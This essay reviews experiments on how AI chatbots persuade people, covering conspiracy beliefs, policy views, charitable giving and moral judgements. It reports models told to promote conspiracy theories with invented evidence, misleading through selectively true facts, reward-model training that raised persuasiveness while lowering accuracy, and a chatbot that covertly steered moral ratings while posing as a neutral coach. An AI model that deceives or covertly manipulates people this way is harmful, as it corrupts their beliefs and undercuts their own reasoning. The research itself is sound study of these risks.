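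True beliefs had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. People may worry about their reputations when they post in public, which might offer some protection in a group deliberation but wouldn't help a person thinking alone with an assistant.

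### Accuracy instructions, refusals and corrections

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The AI still reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were plainly false fell to 5.9%, from 22.8% with the ordinary instructions.

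Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made little attempt to do so and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did follow its instructions, its effect was 64% as large as when it was allowed to lie.

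An AI can mislead people with true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, it can mention that a government once ran a secret programme and that officials refused to comment on another, and leave the listener to connect the two. In conversations in which the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose even in the quarter with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find little wrong with many of these conversations.

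The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 17.1 when it argued against. The figures were 20.9 and 18.5 for xAI's Grok 4, and 16.1 and 25.3 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude produced the largest rise even though only 41% of its pro-conspiracy claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini, which suggests that a model can mislead people without relying mostly on false claims.

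OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and in 16% of all these conversations it refused. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points in these conversations. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this misuse, but three of the four developers had not done so.

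Corrections also worked well. After a misleading conversation, participants read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o instructed to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below where it started.

But these corrections came within minutes, from a model that had read the whole misleading conversation. Participants had just learned that the AI had probably misled them, which people outside a laboratory might never find out. The experiments also cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers had to correct everyone before the experiment ended.

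In the pooled results, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions, while people who used AI often changed theirs less. Political views, religion and age made no clear difference. If frequent use makes people more resistant, the risk may shrink as people use AI more, but frequent users may have been harder to persuade in the first place. A long reflection in which people learn to trust their assistants could make them easier to persuade.

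### How long the changes last

The fall in belief in the 2024 experiment was unusually persistent. When the researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the conversations would still have lowered belief by 12.7 points on average.

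Changes in people's views on policy fade much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with an AI that argued for a policy. One month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. At that rate, a shift of 13 points would shrink to about five.

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) examined whether the kind of argument matters. The 632 American participants rated the idea of legal kidney markets from 1 to 9, then either wrote a paragraph about their own view or talked for a few minutes with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The AI argued for legal markets by appealing to overall welfare, moral duties or emotion, or by telling a story. All four kinds of argument raised support immediately, by a little over half a point on average.

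Seven weeks later, only people who had heard a story were still significantly more favourable than at the start. This does not show that stories have a longer-lasting effect than other arguments, because the four styles did not differ significantly from one another. Sheen tested each style separately, and the result for stories only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.045), while the result for welfare arguments fell just short (p = 0.08). When Sheen combined the styles and compared them with the control group, the AI's effect was clear after one week but no longer significant after seven or eighteen weeks. Only 350 people were left by the last survey, so it could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

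The experiments differ in too many ways to show why changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted longer than changes in policy views. Perhaps a good answer to a factual question removes a person's main reason for a belief, and nothing in daily life puts that reason back. Policy views rest on many considerations, and someone persuaded to support higher taxes will soon hear from a colleague who opposes them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that participants' moral ratings were still different two weeks after a chatbot conversation, although this explanation suggests that such changes might fade, since people also pick up moral views from family and friends.

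Fading would help only if a society waited for it before deciding. When a constitutional convention has to finish in a month, a belief that loses 60% of its strength by then can still affect the vote. Delegates might also talk to their assistants every day, and none of these experiments measured the effects of months of daily use.

People can keep a changed belief without remembering why they changed it. In Sheen's second experiment, which also covered free trade, people who said they vividly remembered the conversation had moved further towards the AI's position, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference to how far they moved. A deliberator could therefore keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, and would then have trouble noticing if those reasons turned out to be bad.

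### Kidney markets and the limits of fact-checking

Most conspiracy theories are easy to check. In the 2026 experiments, automated fact-checking rated 91% of participants' theories false and 2% true, so it was usually clear which AI had left people with the more accurate belief.

It is harder to judge whether an opinion about kidney markets is correct. Sheen chose to argue for them partly because about 80% of economists supported the idea in one survey, compared with 44% of the public in another. The thesis also cites an estimate that paying donors would save 5,000 to 10,000 lives a year in the United States. Economists are well placed to check that estimate, but they have no special authority on whether it is wrong to let poor people sell parts of their bodies. If someone moves from 4 to 5 on Sheen's scale and stays there for eighteen weeks, the survey shows that the change lasted, but not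 whether it was for the better.

The accuracy instruction would also do less on a moral question. It helped against conspiracy theories because most of them are false, so a truthful AI has little good evidence to offer for them. An AI arguing for or against eating meat could cite many true facts on either side, from the lives of battery hens to the livelihoods of herders. The instruction would stop it from lying, but it could still steer people by which facts it mentioned. Corrections would also help less, since there might be no false claims to rebut. A model could refuse to argue for the wrong side, as GPT-5.2 did with conspiracy theories, only if its developers had already decided which side was wrong.

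The experiments support using AI to sort out the factual part of a moral disagreement. Suppose a mother opposes compulsory vaccination because she thinks vaccines cause autism. A truthful assistant could help her find out that they don't, and the evidence suggests that many people in her position would become less sure of the claim. She might still oppose compulsion because she thinks parents should decide what happens to their children's bodies. The assistant could argue with her about that too and might change her mind, but checking the facts wouldn't show whether it had corrected a mistake.

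## Why information at speed makes AI persuasive

Speeding up reflection would multiply the effect of whatever makes conversations with AI persuasive, so it matters what that is. If an AI changes minds mainly by being friendly, people could ask for a less friendly one, but the solution is less obvious if it persuades with facts, because people want facts from it.

### Changing one part of the conversation at a time

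*Just the facts* tested this on conspiracy theories. In its first experiment, 1,290 American adults who believed a theory discussed it with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the conversation.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform people and not to persuade them | 11.6 |
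| Short replies | The AI kept its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive | 13.8 |
| Open persuasion | Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Participants went in expecting a debate | 11.9 |
| General summary | The sentence that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before they explained their evidence | 10.3 |
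| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts made a clear difference. Under the ban, GPT-4 still told participants that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and the first responders. This approach moved participants about a third as far as the standard conversation did.

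A single message produced most of the effect of a full conversation. In a second experiment with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 points after one message tailored to the person's theory. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about something else.

The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, more than half the standard effect, so a friendly tone might still add a point or two. The ban on facts also removed several things at once, including figures, sources and logical argument, so it is unclear which of them people responded to.

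The short replies are the most interesting case for concerns about speed. The AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 factual claims instead of about 26, with no sign of a weaker effect. Perhaps a believer needs only the few facts that answer his own reasons, although research on political opinions suggests that the number of facts matters more than that.

### Training an AI to persuade makes it less accurate

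*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points towards its side, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that persuasion researchers have recommended, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points.

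The researchers also trained some models to persuade. They built a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the first AI wrote at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download, and made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to each person's background and opinions, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

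Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When told to concentrate on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points. After OpenAI's ordinary updates, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

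The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making false claims. If so, a company that rewards its assistant for changing minds could make it misleading without intending to.

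Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions on 60 of the same issues and counted about two claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If the amount of information matters this much, AI should beat even very good human persuaders, because no human can type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Each person discussed a policy or a charity by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. Policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI was instructed to focus on facts.

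| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, about three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
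| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about eight more hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each group of humans, except the ordinary members of the public, competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters and the top performers from the tournament, which had started with 1,154 people, also earned a bonus for each conversation, and the bonus grew with their effect relative to the AI's. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues themselves. Even so, no individual beat the AI's average by more than luck would explain. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

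The coaching lasted two four-hour sessions. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect grew by only about one point, which could have been chance.

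The AI was also better than humans at persuading people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. It is easy to give away part of a pound you have just received, so this result is weak evidence about larger sacrifices.

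These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's and the canvassers' effects on donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new bonus.

### Holding the AI to human speed

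The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers tested whether this difference in speed and length explained the AI's lead by making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to roughly 50 words.

Once slowed, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. People rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about the same amount. Their sense of being understood fell by only about seven points. This is good evidence that the AI had beaten the debaters by supplying more information, and that it was no better than they were at choosing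 what to say in fifty words.

Even when slowed down, the AI moved people by almost 10 points, roughly 70% of its effect at full speed (about 14 points). That made it as persuasive as elite debaters who had done about eight hours of paid research across the ten issues and then received about eight hours of coaching. Few people would want to settle their values after hearing only one side from someone that persuasive.

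The researchers also changed the length of the messages and the delay between them at the same time. Perhaps only the length mattered, in which case long pauses would just annoy people. The short replies in the conspiracy experiment don't rule out an effect of length, because they still averaged nearly 200 words, more than three times as long as the slowed AI's messages. They also dealt with beliefs that a single good fact can undermine, which is less true of opinions about policy.

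A pause of a minute and a half is also very different from slow deliberation. If checking a claim takes three minutes, checking all 37 claims from a full-speed conversation would take almost two hours. Checking the slowed AI's 12 claims would take 36 minutes, still far longer than the pauses allowed. The experiment did not test what people conclude when they have years to reflect.

The study also did not test whether the same information persuades people less when it arrives slowly. The conversations had at most ten rounds, so an AI that wrote less per round also said less overall. In a real deliberation, people could talk to a slow assistant for longer. If 37 claims spread over a month move someone as far as 37 claims in 15 minutes, slowing the assistant would only postpone its influence. If the slower claims move her less because she has checked some of them, the extra time is valuable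 mainly because she used it to check.

### Arguing back

People may also resist AI less than they resist one another. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to another participant, while others knew it was a chatbot. Those who knew argued back less and changed their minds more.

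The reason seems to be that people see no point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, many participants described an AI's position as fixed in its code, or doubted that it could really hold an opinion. When another person disagrees with us, we often want to win them over, so we look for objections. Tomaino found that this urge is weaker with an AI.

Objecting matters for reflection because it is one of the main ways to find out whether an argument is any good. Suppose an assistant tells a woman that she owes her parents nothing for raising her, since she never asked them to. She might reply that a drowning man too far gone to ask for help still owes something to the person who pulls him out. The assistant would then have to explain the difference, and she would learn something about what she thinks gratitude requires. If she just reads on, she may accept the argument without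 discovering that she had an answer to it. Her objections also bring her own experience into the conversation, so the less she objects, the more the conclusion depends on the assistant.

It is unclear how general this effect is. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought the AI was a human. The topic may explain the difference. People have little to say back when a person or an AI explains why the flag on the moon seems to wave, but everyone can think of a reason to exercise in the evening. Moral questions are more like exercise, so it would matter more if people didn't argue back.

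Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, instant messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. But opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human debaters' did. So people may have thought about the AI's messages as much as others thought about the debaters' shorter ones.

### Good evidence or a lot of claims

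On a benign reading of these results, people change their minds because they have finally been given good evidence. An AI without facts persuaded people much less, and participants who became less sure of a conspiracy theory mostly said that facts and logic had convinced them. *Just the facts* also reports that the original debunking conversations had a larger effect on people who described themselves as willing to revise their beliefs. When Costello and colleagues limited GPT-4o to accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but no worse at refuting them. This would be expected if people respond to evidence and there is more evidence for true claims than for false ones.

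The worrying interpretation is that people are persuaded by the number of claims, even though they cannot check them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match).

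A comparison of 13 groups can't prove that making more claims is what persuades people, because the groups differed in other ways. More claims might also persuade for a legitimate reason, since an AI that makes 37 points is more likely than one that makes 12 to raise the one that matters to a particular person.

Questions with known answers provide better evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. In the third experiment, the AI was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student had answered correctly and very confidently, and the AI argued for the wrong answer.

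Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the AI. On the fifth question, they gave in to the AI 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Other students never learned the correct answers, and the AI's record made no reliable difference to how often they gave in. They gave in 38% of the time if the AI had been right and 48% of the time if it had been wrong on all four earlier questions.

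The students could judge arguments to some extent. In the first conversations of two earlier experiments, on questions they felt confident about, the AI persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure of, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. So people seem able to judge an argument when they already know something about the subject, but they need the assistant least in those cases.

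Both readings are partly right. People want reasons, since sympathy and stories did comparatively little to change their beliefs about conspiracies. But at the pace of these conversations they often can't tell good reasons from bad ones, so their conclusions depend on the assistant's honesty and on what it chooses to mention. Someone reflecting on a moral question is in much the same position as the students who never learned the correct answers.

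An experiment could separate the two readings by varying the number and quality of claims independently. Researchers would choose hard questions with known answers and have an AI argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. The AI would make five claims in some conversations and thirty in others, in messages of the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five claims move people 6 points towards right answers and 4 points towards wrong ones. If thirty claims move them 14 points towards right answers and still 4 towards wrong ones, the extra information has helped them judge. If thirty claims move them 14 points towards right answers and 12 towards wrong ones, they are mostly responding to quantity. Giving half the participants an hour to check the claims before answering would show whether time helps, which the human-speed condition could not.

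A moral question has no right answer to score against, so researchers would have to vary how relevant the claims are. They could ask people on both sides of the debate about eating meat which true facts are relevant to the question and which aren't. An AI would then argue one side using either thirty facts that both sides consider relevant or thirty that both consider irrelevant. If the irrelevant facts changed people's views nearly as much as the relevant ones, an honest assistant could change someone's moral views without giving them a good reason.

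## How AI conversation changes moral judgements

Moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, so researchers can only measure how far a person's judgement moves, how long the change lasts and whether anything else changes with it. Experiments on moral judgement are newer and mostly smaller than those on factual beliefs, and nearly all use short invented scenarios.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

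*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is the most direct test of whether a chatbot can push moral judgements in either direction. Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong released it in April 2026. They had 53 young adults rate eight scenes on a nine-point scale, from not immoral at all to extremely immoral. In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. The researchers picked scenes that pilot participants had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move either way.

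After rating each scene, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and secretly tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. After each conversation, participants rated the scene again, and 47 of them rated all eight scenes once more about two weeks later.

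The chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral coach and never reveal which way it was pushing. To make participants judge more strictly, it asked about foreseeable harm or people they had overlooked. To make them more lenient, it asked about the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under, or whether the damage could be undone. A fair-minded friend might raise any of these points, but the chatbot steered people by choosing which ones to raise.

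The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who had both kinds of conversation and completed the follow-up. They also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved.

| What the chatbot did | Rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | Immorality | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| | Punishment | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | Immorality | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
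| | Punishment | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Chatted about something else | Immorality | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| | Punishment | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

### Ratings that would have moved anyway

These results probably overstate the chatbot's influence, because it always pushed ratings towards the middle, where they would have drifted anyway. A rating of 3 partly reflects what someone thinks and partly reflects chance, such as her mood or a word she misread. People who give an unusually low rating will therefore tend to give a higher one next time, and people who give an unusually high rating a lower one, even if nobody argues with them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

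The flat average in the control rounds doesn't rule this out. It was close to the midpoint because it mixed high ratings with low ones. If the high ones drifted down and the low ones drifted up, the average would have stayed at 5.4.

Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by splitting the control scenes into those that people first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Straight after the conversation, ratings had not changed significantly in either set, and ratings of the scenes that the chatbot had argued about had moved significantly more. In the lenient direction, the result only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.045). The immediate effect is probably real, because people can easily remember a rating they gave a few minutes earlier and so are unlikely to drift much from it.

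The two-week result is less convincing. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed roughly the same after the second rating, which the researchers take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But over the same period, the control scenes with high first ratings dropped significantly, although no chatbot had discussed them, so the chatbot's effect relative to the control shrank. Some of the lasting drop would have happened without the chatbot, but the supplement compares only successive ratings, so it doesn't show how much. In the stricter direction, only about 20 people were left for this comparison, and the difference was not significant.

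The paper also claims that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, based on effect sizes of about 0.7 to 1.6 SD straight after the conversation and about 1.0 to 2.1 SD at the follow-up. However, the ratings themselves did not change significantly between those two points, and drift could explain the small change that did occur.

Participants rated the chatbot that tried to persuade them and the one that chatted about cats and dogs as about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that people did not notice the influence. The similar ratings are weak evidence for this, because a customer can like a salesman while knowing that he is trying to sell something. It is also unclear what the second chatbot was supposed to convince participants of. The researchers could have asked participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

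Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every scene would have avoided the drift problem. Drift would then have affected both directions equally, so any gap between them would have come from the chatbot.

### A rule-based model and an outcome-based one

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version followed deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other followed utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

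In the first experiment, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with their assigned model and answered each one again. Two weeks after that, they answered them alone once more.

One dilemma can't show which outlook a person has. Someone who refuses to torture a suspect to find a bomb may care a great deal about rules, or may not care much about outcomes. The researchers used ten dilemmas in which the benefit of doing harm would outweigh the harm, and ten in which the benefit would be too small, so that people with either outlook would reject the harm. A person's outcome score is the share of low-benefit harms she rejects minus the share of high-benefit harms she rejects. Her rule score is the share of high-benefit harms she rejects, divided by one minus her outcome score. If she rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and five of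 the ten high-benefit ones, her outcome score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and her rule score is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

Each model raised the score that matched its own outlook and barely changed the other. The rule-based model raised rule scores by 0.83 SD, of which 0.60 remained two weeks later. The outcome-based model raised outcome scores by 0.84 SD, of which 0.68 remained. The declines of 0.23 and 0.16 SD are too similar, in groups of about 60 people, to give much support to Lyu and colleagues' suggestion that only the shift towards rules fades. They base that suggestion on the fact that only the decline in rule scores was statistically significant.

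This comparison shows the effect of swapping one model for the other, and regression to the mean can't explain the result because both groups started with almost the same scores. Their outcome scores were nearly one SD apart straight after the conversations and 0.73 SD apart two weeks later. Although this gap is large, the choice of model accounts for only about 19% of the variance in scores at first and about 12% two weeks later. Random error in the scores makes these shares look smaller than they are. Even so, after people had discussed twenty dilemmas with a model that always took the same outlook, their answers still depended mostly on differences between individuals.

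The follow-up reused the dilemmas participants had discussed, so some may have remembered their answers without having changed how they think. The researchers waited two weeks partly to make this less likely.

### Advice with and without reasons

Neither experiment clearly shows whether people responded to the chatbot's arguments or merely to the side it took. The difference matters for reflection. A man who stops eating octopus because his sister says it is wrong has deferred to her. If she tells him how injured octopuses behave and he stops because he finds that troubling, he has weighed her reasons and the conclusion is much more his own.

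In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate the two with three studies of British adults. The studies used everyday dilemmas between selfish and altruistic choices. For example, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds out that a buyer online would pay $300.

In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than people who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher made no significant difference to how far participants followed it, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

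In the second study, 490 people first put questions to an assistant called AdviceAI, which was instructed to give half of them useless advice. When one participant asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this version's advice about 71 points lower than the good version's. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, and the quality of its earlier advice made no significant difference to how far they followed it.

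In the third study, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people. Some read plausible reasons for it, some read only the recommendation padded with a restatement of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for too little. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons did not move them significantly further. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it.

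The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points when the advice came with good reasons. The reasons could have added three of those points, but the study was too small to confirm this. Participants who read good reasons said the advice was better supported and had made them rethink more, but this hardly showed in their answers.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read advice from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser. When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% of those it advised to push thought that pushing was right, compared with 27% of those it advised not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The moral adviser had much the same effect.

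A vote among these people would have gone opposite ways depending on one sentence of advice. The experiment probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't remember who had advised them or what the advice was. Participants also judged the question only after reading the advice, so nobody knows how many changed their minds. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it.

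These findings seem to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which the AI lost about two-thirds of its effect when it couldn't use facts. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory may be hearing the relevant facts for the first time, whereas everybody knows that promises matter and that an extra $100 is useful. Reasons may have more effect on moral questions that involve unfamiliar facts, such as what we owe to wild animals. People can also respond to something other than a verdict, since the Hong Kong chatbot never openly recommended a rating and worked mainly by asking questions.

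### The nearest match to AI-authored reflection

Deference without regard to reasons is the closest thing in these experiments to AI-authored reflection. Most of the advice's effect came from the recommendation itself, whose direction the researchers had chosen in advance. If participants had been weighing the reasons, removing them should have weakened the advice considerably. Most participants in the third study by Landes and colleagues also said that the AI had not affected their answers, so they might well have defended those answers afterwards as their own.

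People who had seen AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance were not measurably less willing to follow its next piece of advice than people who had seen it give good advice, as long as the new advice looked all right. Deference can be reasonable when the adviser has a good record, but AdviceAI's record can't have been their reason for trusting it, since they could see that the dance recommendation was ridiculous. Landes and colleagues think that people check only whether advice "seems good enough". In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, students who learned the correct answers became much less willing to follow an AI that had been wrong.

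The match is far from complete. Participants spent a few minutes on somebody else's laptop sale and had nothing at stake, and most of them shifted their judgements only part of the way. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home would presumably think harder about what an assistant told her.

On the other hand, people may be easier to persuade when they find a moral question hard. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about the bridge case and about a milder version, in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answer. About 37% reversed their judgement in the bridge case and 32% in the switch case. People who had been less confident, or who had found the question harder, were more likely to change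 their minds. General trust in AI and experience with it did not predict who changed their minds. Among the older adults, those with lower cognitive test scores were more likely to reverse their judgement in the bridge case.

Everyone in this study received a counterargument, so some people might have reversed their answers only because they had to answer twice. But if less confident people really are easier to sway, that is a problem for fast reflection, because people are unsure about most of the questions that a long reflection would have to settle, such as what rights digital minds should have.

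### A changed rating and a changed value

A person's rating can change without any change in what they care about. Suppose a woman rates the wrongness of a teacher hitting a child with a ruler at 7, then at 6 after talking to a chatbot. She may now object less to adults hitting children, or she may be picturing a lighter tap or saving the high numbers for worse things. The survey would record the same one-point drop in all three cases, but only the first would be a change in her values.

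A change in values should also affect what she thinks should happen to the teacher, how she judges cases she hasn't discussed, and what she is willing to give up. It should persist when she encounters people who disagree.

The punishment ratings from Hong Kong are a first check on the claim about values, and they support it only weakly. They did not change significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it argued for strictness they were significantly higher only at the two-week follow-up. A combined measure of both directions showed a modest effect straight after the conversations and none two weeks later. Teng and colleagues reasonably point out that they had told the chatbot to change only immorality ratings, and that judging an act is different from wanting to punish it. Someone can decide that it is worse than she thought for a man to insult his wife's cooking, and still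 not want him punished. But the average punishment ratings did move in the chatbot's direction, about half as far as the immorality ratings, and 26 people are too few to tell a small effect from none. These people may have changed their values slightly, but the experiment is far from showing that they did.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the conversations changed people's views on policies they had not discussed. In their second experiment, 274 Americans either talked through the 20 dilemmas with one of the two models or answered them alone. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies on a seven-point scale, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, limits on gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The researchers estimate that the rule-based model, by raising people's rule scores, lowered support for free choice on abortion by about half a point and for compulsory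 vaccination by 0.44 points. They found similar but mostly smaller effects on nearly all the other policies. The outcome-based model raised outcome scores, but this had no detectable effect on support for any policy.

These estimates are indirect. Each one multiplies the model's effect on rule scores, which it raised, by the strength of the link between rule scores and opposition to the policy. Random assignment supports only the first number. People with high rule scores may oppose abortion because they are religious, in which case raising someone's rule score in a conversation wouldn't make her oppose abortion.

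The range of policies is also odd. Caring about rules readily explains why someone would object to torture, but less easily explains why she would object to limits on guns. Lyu and colleagues argue that such people would rather leave things as they are than risk taking part in a wrong. A more mundane possibility is that people who had just spent an hour or so agreeing that harmful acts are inappropriate kept disapproving of whatever came next. That mood might fade within hours, whereas a changed value would still be there a month later.

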